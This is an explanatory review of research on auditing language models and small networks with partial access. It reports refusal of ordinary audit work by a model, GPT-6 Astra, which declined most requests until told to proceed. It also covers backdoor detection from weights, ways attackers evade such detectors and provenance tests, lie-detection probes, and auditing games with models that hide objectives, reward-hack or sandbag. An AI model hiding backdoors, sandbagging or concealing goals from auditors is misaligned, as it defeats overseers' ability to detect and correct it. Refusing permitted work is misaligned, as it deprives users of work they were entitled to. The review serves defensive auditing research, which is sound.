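A LoRA adapter is a small add-on that changes a language model's behaviour by adding corrections to some of its weight matrices. People share adapters online, and any of them could contain a backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads only the corrections to one layer's four attention matrices. It calculates five statistics for each correction, including how strongly it is concentrated in a few directions. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is a simple rule that needs few directions, so its correction should be more concentrated than one that teaches general skills.

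For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It then correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind. By the rule of three, its miss rate for such attacks on any one model could still be as high as 6%.

Every adapter changed only layer 21, the same layer the detector read, so the detector had access to everything that differed from the public base model. The result therefore doesn't show that reading one layer out of many is enough. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also measured how well clean and backdoored adapters separated when placed at other layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, separation was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27, but only 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. They also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

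Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took on a harder problem, in which fine-tuning can change every layer and the auditor reads only some of them. The method tries to name the trigger without ever running the suspect model:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves the changes that fine-tuning made.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, take the base model's internal representation of that token, multiply it by the change in each matrix that reads from the running sum, and measure the size of the result.
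3. Do the same for several clean fine-tunes, and express the suspect's result as a number of standard deviations above the clean average.
4. Report the token with the highest score in any of the layers read, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The comparison with clean fine-tunes is essential because all fine-tunes of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

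Khilar planted backdoors in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The models answered questions correctly unless the prompt contained a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method read five of the first nine layers, out of 24 in one model and 32 in the other. In all 14 ordinary cases, the token the method ranked first out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger phrase.

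Khilar then tested whether an attacker could evade the method. When Khilar left the first six layers unchanged during fine-tuning, the traces moved to later layers that the method still read, and it identified the trigger in 12 out of 14 cases. When Khilar left the first 13 layers unchanged and then filled them with random noise or with weights from a clean fine-tune, the method failed in all 16 attempts. The noise left every backdoor at full strength, while the clean weights destroyed half of them. An attacker who knows which layers an auditor reads can therefore put the backdoor in other layers without weakening it.

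Reading more layers did not solve the problem. In one of these models, reading only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a trigger token first, but reading layers 0 to 20 did not. Layers with no trace of the trigger can produce high scores by chance, and a method that reports the highest score from any layer picks up these false positives. Wider access helps only if the auditor has a good way to combine evidence from different layers.

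In another attack, Khilar added a training penalty that discouraged the signal the detector measures, without relying on hiding places. The detector then failed on all eight models, although in each model a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places it examined. Reporting the top token from each place would have caught all eight, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause on clean models.

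It is unclear whether these methods work at the scale of current commercial models. Khilar cites an earlier detector that also uses only weights. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar's method needs the base model and a few clean fine-tunes of it. For a closed model, the developer would have to supply these too, and the auditor would have to trust that the fine-tunes were clean.

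### Testing whether one model derives from another

Developers often build a model by further training someone else's. When the original owner or the public wants to know whether a model was built this way, a provenance test can look for signs of it in the weights. In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community used such a test to accuse Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun et al., 2025) sets out the case. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied having built it by further training another company's model.

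The test calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gives four sequences per model, with one number for every layer. Yoon and colleagues rescale each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then correlate the corresponding sequences of two models. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequence by interpolation. They avoid relying on feed-forward matrices because Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen2.5-14B is not, and converting one kind into the other can change those matrices directly.

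For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward matrices of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B also resembled each other closely. The team also checked known cases of derivation. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had almost exactly the same sequences as the original. Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, remained very similar to its parent.

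These checks show that the test can recognise derived models, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would wrongly classify an independent model as derived. Correlations within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as the natural variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. If similar training methods can produce a correlation of 0.9 without copying, 0.927 is only slightly above the range they can explain. Twelve models, several of them from the same developer, are also too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

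A second problem is that some weights grow steadily with depth, as Garbers and Oh found for the matrices that write to the running sum. Two sequences that both rise in a straight line have a correlation of 1, whoever trained the models. The output matrix writes to the running sum, so its correlation, the highest in the Pangu case, is the one that a shared trend with depth could most easily produce. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless consider it particularly significant, because they expect further training to alter output matrices more than the others. Removing the trend first and comparing the irregularities that remain would be more convincing.

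The test is also easy to evade. Multiplying a layer's query weights and any query biases by 2, and dividing its key weights and any key biases by 2, leaves the attention scores unchanged because the model multiplies queries by keys. The same method works for the value and output matrices. Someone who used a different factor in each layer could scramble all four sequences without changing what the model does. Rescaling each sequence as a whole, as Yoon and colleagues do, does not undo this. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of independent training.

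None of these objections shows that Huawei trained the model from scratch. The resemblance is unusual among the models in the comparison, and it extends to several kinds of matrix. Since both models' weights are public, anyone could also compare individual weights in matching positions. In a random sample of a million positions, the correlation between unrelated matrices would normally be within 0.002 of zero, so even a small inherited component would stand out. This test works only if the matrices have the same shape and nobody has reordered the neurons. A correlation near zero would not rule out inherited weights, because the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reports could have erased the similarity.

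Later provenance tests use other fingerprints. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the spectra of weight matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. *TokenPrint* (2026) does calibrate its fingerprint, using 32 public models from nine developer families, and considers 33 possible ancestors for each model it tests.

A provenance test works well with partial access if the auditor sees a small sample of weights from every layer. If weights follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, 5,000 random weights from a matrix give its standard deviation to within about 1%. Sampling all 320 attention matrices of Llama 3 70B this way would take 1.6 million weights, or 0.002% of the model. Complete access to eight randomly chosen layers would provide thousands of times as many weights but be much less useful. With only eight points in each sequence, a measured correlation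 of 0.93 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99, even assuming the layers are independent. Many of the pairs that Yoon and colleagues treat as unrelated have correlations at least as high as the lower end of that range.

### Models that depend on a few weights

A sample of weights can also be very misleading. Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that deleting a single weight can wreck a model with billions of them. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had identified. They measured perplexity and accuracy on four-option school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

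| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Subramanian and colleagues then set two of the largest weights to zero in each of five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with almost no effect. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. But they chose these weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had found the weights for the first group by running text through a model and tracing abnormally large activations back to their source. The five other models may have super weights that selecting by size missed.

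The experiment shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.20) are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (0.83), yet deleting them does no harm. This makes super weights especially hard to find by sampling. A random 5% of OLMo-1B's weights would miss both critical weights nine times out of ten, and an auditor who received one could not tell from its value that it mattered.

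Activations are much more useful here. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text passages through OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes every time, and the list stopped changing after about 100 passages. An auditor with activations from a hundred ordinary prompts could therefore find these positions, but would need access to most of the model because they lie between layers 1 and 12 of 16.

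A single layer can also dominate an average. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) rounds the weights of one layer at a time to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values, and measures how much worse the model predicts text. In Qwen2.5-3B, rounding one early layer raised the prediction loss by 10.5 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 36,000. The effect was 65 times that of rounding the next most sensitive layer, and the paper attributes it to outlier weights.

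An auditor who drew eight of this model's 36 layers at random would miss the sensitive one 78% of the time. In those cases, the estimated average effect would be at most 0.16 nats, while the true average is at least 0.29. Always including the first few layers in the sample, as a take-all stratum, would have prevented the error. Reading all the weights does not help if the auditor measures the wrong thing. HAWQ-V2, a method that scores layers mainly by the curvature of the loss, failed to mark this layer for protection.

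### Running a network with weights missing

An auditor who has most of a model's weights might hope to fill in the rest and run it. *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022) studies the same approach when a thief uses it. A network's owner runs it on someone else's server and encrypts its weights to prevent theft. Encryption makes the network much slower, so the researchers wanted to know how few weights the owner could hide and still prevent theft. In their experiment, the thief knows the architecture but has no data for retraining, and replaces the hidden weights with zeros, the average of the visible weights in the same layer, or random numbers.

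The CIFAR-10 network classified about 80% of images correctly with all its weights. When the owner hid the largest 10% of the weights, the thief's best accuracy across ten runs and all the replacement rules was 44%. When the owner hid 30%, accuracy was close to 10%, the same as guessing.

Hiding the large weights may explain less of this drop than it appears, because the owner also hid the biases in all these runs. The biases make up only about 0.1% of the network's numbers, but hiding them alone and replacing them with zeros reduced accuracy to about 58% in one trained network and 38% in another. A developer who withheld only the biases could truthfully say that it had shared 99.9% of such a network, but the auditor still couldn't run it properly. A simpler network for recognising handwritten digits was much more robust, with an average accuracy of about 80% even when the owner hid half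 of its weights at random.

Losing a whole layer damages transformers less, because the running sum carries earlier results past the gap. Of the layers Garcia deleted from Qwen3-8B, the one whose loss did the least harm contains nearly 200 million weights, while deleting two weights ruins OLMo-1B. An auditor can therefore infer very little about how the rest of a model will behave from the share that is missing.

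If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can fill in the missing parts with the public model's weights, which is a better option than using zeros. Khilar used a similar substitution to locate backdoors. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the detector had read, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. No group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor to work. In three models, it stopped working only after Khilar reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

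Because of this redundancy, an auditor may be able to reproduce a behaviour even when a layer is missing. But if replacing a layer changes nothing, that doesn't show the layer was uninvolved, because other layers may have the same effect. Traces of a behaviour can also remain in the weights after the behaviour is gone. In one model, Khilar's attempt to disguise a backdoor accidentally destroyed it, but the detector still identified the trigger phrase. An auditor who finds such a trace should therefore test the phrase on the model before reporting a working backdoor.

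### Which properties a sample can estimate

Training adjusts most of a network's weights in response to the same data, so evidence of how the network was trained tends to be found throughout its weights, though a behaviour or a weakness may depend on a much smaller part of the network.

| Property | Where the evidence is | What a random sample of weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values and activation function | Almost everywhere, in small image classifiers | Identify them from a few thousand neighbouring weights |
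| Accuracy | In every layer of very small networks | Rank networks, given thousands of known examples |
| Descent from another model | In every layer | Give good evidence, if it includes some weights from each layer |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Mostly in mid-depth feed-forward matrices | Include some of the relevant weights, but not measure their joint effect |
| Sensitivity to rounding | In one layer of Qwen2.5-3B | Probably miss it, if the sample has few layers |
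| Super weights | In one to six weights per model | Almost certainly miss them, if the sample is small |

The entry on refusal relies on Zong and colleagues' finding that the effects of separate blocks are not additive. Developers have little control over where training leaves most of its traces, but someone who plants a backdoor can choose which layers to change, so backdoors have no fixed place in the table. In Khilar's models, an ordinary fine-tune left traces of the trigger in the early layers, where a sample of layers could pick them up, but an attacker could move them.

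An auditor cannot tell from the sample alone whether a property is spread across many weights or depends on a few. Two random samples of OLMo-1B's weights would agree closely on the size of a typical weight, but both would probably miss the two weights on which the model depends. Agreement between samples is therefore not evidence that a property is widely spread. To find that out, the auditor needs to delete or replace each part of a similar model with public weights and measure what changes.

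## Experiments that vary how much of the model auditors see

Researchers can also leave a model whole and vary how much of it an auditor sees. If they know the right answer in advance, they can measure how much hiding each part reduces the audit's accuracy. Goyal and colleagues did this with thousands of small classifiers and four large language models. Other groups have run auditing games, in which people or AI agents search for a behaviour that researchers planted in a model.

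### Varying access, data and compute together

Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, data and compute. They measured access by the number of layers the auditor could see, counted from the output inward, data by the number of queries, and compute by the number of parameters in the auditor's probe. For each combination, they trained a probe to carry out the audit and scored it on cases it had not seen. They did this 64 times per combination, using eight draws of the data and eight random starts for each draw.

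The probe consists of blocks, one for each level of access. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs gets one block. When the auditor also receives the logit, the researchers freeze the first block, train a second one on the new information, and train a small final layer that combines the two. They repeat this for each further level of access, moving towards the input. The parameter limit applies to each block separately, so an auditor with more access also has a larger probe.

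Goyal and colleagues plot the scores as a contour map, in which each contour line connects combinations of resources that give equally good audits. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to an axis, more of that axis's resource makes no difference. For example, in detecting lies by Gemma-3 27B, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer gave an average AUROC of 0.932, and 100 transcripts with one late layer gave 0.930. These combinations lie almost on the same contour line, so for this model and task, adding the layer to 100 transcripts helped about as much as adding 2,900 more transcripts.

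### Fairness gaps

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. One input marked which of two groups a case belonged to. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap in treatment varied widely across classifiers. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses, and had to estimate the gap for classifiers that were not in its training data.

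Access to the hidden layers hardly mattered, reducing the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 for a gap that ranges from 0 to 1. Enlarging the probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and raising the number of queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. The small effect of hidden-layer access is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor sees at every level of access.

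Even the small gain from access may be partly an artefact. It appeared mainly when a small probe read many queries. With 100 queries, the probe's input contains 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes pass them all through a single neuron. Each further level of access adds another block, so some of the improvement could come from the extra block rather than the layer it reads.

### Substituted answers

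Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice a developer reporting the result for a different input. They trained 1,500 classifiers of the same design and replaced half of the responses with those for substitute inputs. For each query, they chose the closest input that received the opposite prediction with similar confidence. When they didn't match for confidence, the substitutes had logits near zero, and a probe given only the logit caught almost all of them. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on how carefully the developer chooses the substitutes.

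When auditors saw only the classifier's prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. Adding the logit raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle hidden layer by almost nothing, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.69 is still weak, but it includes probes trained on a single query point per classifier, which did little better than guessing at every level of access. Using more than about 100 query points brought little improvement.

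An auditor who opened only the last two hidden layers would have seen the benefit of access fade and might have stopped there, one layer before the benefit returned. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is next to the input and keeps information that later layers discard. It might even be sufficient on its own, but the researchers always opened the layers from the output inward, so they never tested a probe on that layer alone.

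The experiment covers activations but not weights, which would be far more useful for this task. The first layer of these classifiers has fewer than 200 weights and biases. An auditor who had them could calculate the first layer's activations for the real query and compare them with the ones the developer reported. If the weights were genuine, this comparison would reveal any substitution that changed those activations.

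### Lies by four language models

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a public collection of model replies labelled as honest or lies. In the part they trained on, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. There were about 5,000 such transcripts for each of the four models. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

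With 3,000 transcripts and the largest probe, the average AUROC was as follows:

| What the probe could read | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 |
| + summary of token probabilities | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| + layer at 97% depth | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| + layers at 95%, 90% and 80% | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
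| + layer at 60% | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| + layer at 20% | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 |

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output. That layer raised the score by 0.13 on average across all settings, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with layers 72, 76 and 78 of Llama-3.3 70B scored 0.987, compared with 0.989 for an auditor who also had layers 16, 48 and 64. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to a running sum, so activations at late layers can still contain information from earlier ones.

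More data did not fully replace access. On average across the models, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without one. Using 3,000 transcripts with a hidden layer gave 0.98. A probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. How well extra transcripts made up for the missing layer varied greatly between models. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer did better than 100 with one (0.883 against 0.849), but for Qwen they did far worse (0.884 against 0.983).

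The gain from access also depends on how well the auditor reads the text. The probe without access to hidden layers received 129 numbers for the question and 129 for the reply, calculated mainly from how often each word or piece of a word occurs, so it could not take word order into account. A language model that read the same transcripts might do much better, and access to the hidden layer would then add less.

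A probe trained on the hidden layer could learn to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of the lie. The researchers obtained the activations by running each transcript through the model again with the system prompt in place, so a late layer may carry traces of that instruction. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

### One layer or several

The table suggests that an auditor can detect lies without seeing most of the model, but this result comes partly from the method. The probe already fitted its training transcripts almost perfectly before it received the layer at 20% depth, so the new block had almost nothing left to learn. Goyal and colleagues also fitted logistic regression, a simpler detector, to all the visible layers at once, which avoids this problem. Its scores were similar, so the early layer does seem to add little for detecting this kind of lie once the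 auditor has the later layers.

The simpler detector, logistic regression, also shows that a fuller view of one layer can replace a summary of several. The main probes use 256 numbers per layer, compressed from the 5,120 neurons of Mistral's running sum. On these compressed values, logistic regression scored 0.971 with one layer and 0.992 with all six. On the uncompressed values, it scored 0.994 with one layer and 0.997 with six. Most of the apparent benefit of Mistral's deeper layers therefore came from making up for the compression. An auditor choosing between short summaries of six layers and all the values from one late layer might do as well with the single layer.

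Boxo and colleagues' results give an auditor who can choose only one layer good reason to avoid the earliest. They do not show whether a middle or a late layer would be better, because no probe read a middle layer without the later ones.

Nordby, Pais and Parrack report a benefit from combining layers in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (2026). This need not contradict the table above. When one layer already gives 0.98, other layers can add at most 0.02, and there is more to gain on tasks where each layer does badly on its own. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that deception probes were only slightly better than black-box detectors. That advantage is much smaller than 0.13, which supports the suspicion that a weak reader of the text made the hidden layer seem more valuable than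 it was.

### Lies the probes had not met

Auditors seldom have labelled examples of the exact kinds of lie a model might tell, so Goyal and colleagues tested their probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lie from the same collection. In one kind, the user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject, and the model picks a different answer from the one it gives when no harmful purpose is stated. In another, the model denies knowing the answer. In a third, it claims the opposite of a character trait it normally reports. With the most data and all six layers, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on these.

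| Kind of lie | Model | Question and reply only | All six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong letter | Llama | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | Mistral | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| False self-description | Llama | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | Gemma | 0.65 | 0.79 |

More access sometimes made the probes worse. When the model chose a wrong letter, the best probes for Llama and Mistral read the token probabilities but no hidden layer, and they scored 0.57 and 0.56. Probes that read all six layers scored at chance for both models. Going from 100 to 3,000 training transcripts also lowered the scores of probes with hidden layers, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, with drops in seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set. The researchers suggest that extra layers and transcripts let a probe fit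 details peculiar to the lies it trains on.

The best score in the table, an AUROC of 0.87, is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe could do well simply by recognising denials. Qwen denied knowing the answer in 587 transcripts, and 540 of those denials were lies. When Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on the denials alone, where it had to separate the false ones from the true, its AUROC fell to 0.62.

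In sampling terms, the new lies had no chance of being included in the auditor's training data. Access to more layers gives the auditor more activations for each example, but it doesn't add examples of the new lies. A score of 0.99 on one kind of lie is therefore very weak evidence that a model's other replies are honest, even if the auditor can see most of its layers.

### How to read the scores

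Goyal and colleagues describe each score as a lower bound, because another method might get more out of the same access, data and compute. The difference between scores at two levels of access can therefore be too large or too small. The experiment overstates what a hidden layer adds if the best possible auditor without access to hidden layers would score well above 0.90, and it understates what the deeper layers add if the probes made poor use of them.

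The contour maps are optimistic because they show the best of 64 runs, which the researchers picked by score on the test data. A real auditor has to choose a probe before knowing how well it will perform. For Mistral with a small probe and only the question and reply, the best run scored 0.806 and the average was 0.777. The figures in both tables above are averages.

The method also needs a researcher who has complete access to the model and knows the right answers. An auditor of a closed model would have to run the method on a public model and assume that the results carry over. Differences among the four models are a reason to be cautious about that assumption. Scores based on only the question and reply ranged from about 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma at the smaller probe size, which the researchers use in their main comparison. Someone who had studied only Gemma would have underestimated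 how much an auditor of Mistral needs to see inside the model.

### Auditing games with human teams

An auditing game is closer to a real audit than training a probe on labelled examples, because the auditors can pursue whatever leads they like. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an influential auditing game with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting good scores in training without doing what the trainers intended. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only send queries to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

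This result is only weak evidence that auditors need access to a model's internals, though people often cite it for that claim. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered more. An auditor who could search the training data might find an objective there without looking at any activations.

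In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for instance to appear less dangerous. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations formed a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

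The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes to the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and classifying all three honest ones as sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers per test. This raised its score to two out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would do at least that well about 80% of the time.

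Each method had a different weakness. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so their transcripts looked like those of a model that really was less capable. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. Training was the most useful method, because a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes also improved the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

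An auditor who may fine-tune a model can therefore remove sandbagging of this kind without first detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own. They also note that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method works. The comparison between the two phases is also loose because the team had already spent 160 hours on the same five models before it was allowed to train them.

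### AuditBench

Human teams are slow, and a team that has learned a model's hidden behaviour can't be used to audit that model again. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

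The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers then added one further tool at a time and ran the agent 16 times on each model. At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a raw text outside the usual chat format: 58.0%
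- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message: 53.2%
- Prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's reply: 51.6%

In each case, a second AI model wrote a varied set of inputs for the agent. Without that help, the three techniques did no better than chat. The techniques don't need access to weights or activations, but they need control over the prompt's format, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer.

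Tools that read or changed activations were less successful overall, and whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations and the same weaker training, they changed it by about one percentage point. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One of the tools, which pushes the model's activations toward honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, because the model then admitted to faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

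White-box tools did help with some individual models. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in only one run out of 16. It did so in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. However, prefilling and text completion each reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped to expose a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, whereas user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on the method used to instil the behaviour.

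Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up the right evidence without improving the audit. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found concepts related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have used the same evidence better, so the result measures what one fairly small auditing model could do with these tools. Access could become more useful as auditing agents improve.

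The white-box access in AuditBench was also quite narrow. The sparse autoencoder read layer 50 of 80 on 50 general prompts, and the activation oracle read layer 40. None of the tools compared the model's weights with those of the original Llama model, although Shone and Dunlap found that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor. AuditBench shows that seeing one layer on a few dozen prompts often helps an auditor less than asking well-chosen questions, but it does not show how an auditor with all the weights would compare.

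### Access to weights and the ability to compute

Auditors with more access to a model can often also do more calculation, and experiments that change both at once cannot show which one helped. This issue arose in November 2026, when Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit the weights of small neural networks directly, and critics objected that some of the demonstrations relied on running code. Two groups have since tested the idea on small networks like those hospitals might use.

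In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks to decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan should go to automated planning or to a physicist. The main networks had 433 parameters. They used the training data to plant a flaw in 18 of these, such as making the network ignore a rule or shifting a safety threshold by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the written rules and a network's weights, but no data and no way to run code. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, including all 15 with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold.

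Simpler methods did as well or better. A basic statistic on the weights, chosen for each type of flaw, picked out the same 15 networks. Without seeing any weights, and limited to 150 requests per network, Claude also detected the flaw in all five networks it tried that had an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, taking two to three minutes. Repairing the networks did require the weights. Claude corrected all 16 networks in which it had found the flaw, usually by changing about three parameters.

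Hidden triggers were much harder to find. Three of the networks sent certain requests to automated planning when the volume to be irradiated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, which is true of about one in 400 random requests. Claude found one of the three triggers by examining the weights and a different one by querying the networks. It also had difficulty declaring a network sound. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers forcing an answer, and in one case it reported a flaw that did not exist. Nusrat and Nusrat regard this difficulty as the most important result for anyone who wants to approve a model for clinical use.

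Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the effects of weight access and computation. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated stroke patients and planted an unusual relationship in some of them. GPT-6 Astra examined the networks under three conditions: with the weights printed in the prompt and no tools, with a calculator that contained the weights, and with a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

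Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but was unreliable on networks of 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, up to the largest size, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Whether the calculator contained the weights made no measurable difference. The wording of the instructions mattered more. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, arguing that the task had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24 requests.

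In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang then trained eight models on data from real patients in the International Stroke Trial and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. Astra could only query the models, and it examined each one three times without knowing which had been altered. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on altered copies. Also giving Astra the weights of two neural networks barely improved its descriptions of them, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

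These results do not carry over easily to language models. With a network that has 20 or 25 inputs and one output, an auditor can use queries to vary each input and most pairs of inputs in a few minutes, but nobody can do that with all the possible prompts of a language model. The flaws also affected a fair share of cases. In the stroke models, for example, the planted subgroups covered 6% to 13% of patients. Where the flaw was rare, as with the radiotherapy triggers, neither queries nor weights were reliable.

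### Few teams and chosen behaviours

A small experiment can show that something is possible. One team that finds a hidden objective shows that its tools can work, and one blue team that accuses three honest models shows that competent auditors with access to activations can be badly wrong. Estimating how often either happens takes many independent cases, and these experiments contain fewer than their run counts suggest. AuditBench involved more than 11,000 runs, but they cover 14 behaviours in versions of a single base model. In the stroke study, the three runs on each model always agreed about the planted flaw. Liu and Yang therefore treat their 72 runs as 24 observations, which widens the 95% interval for the success rate to between 80% and 99%.

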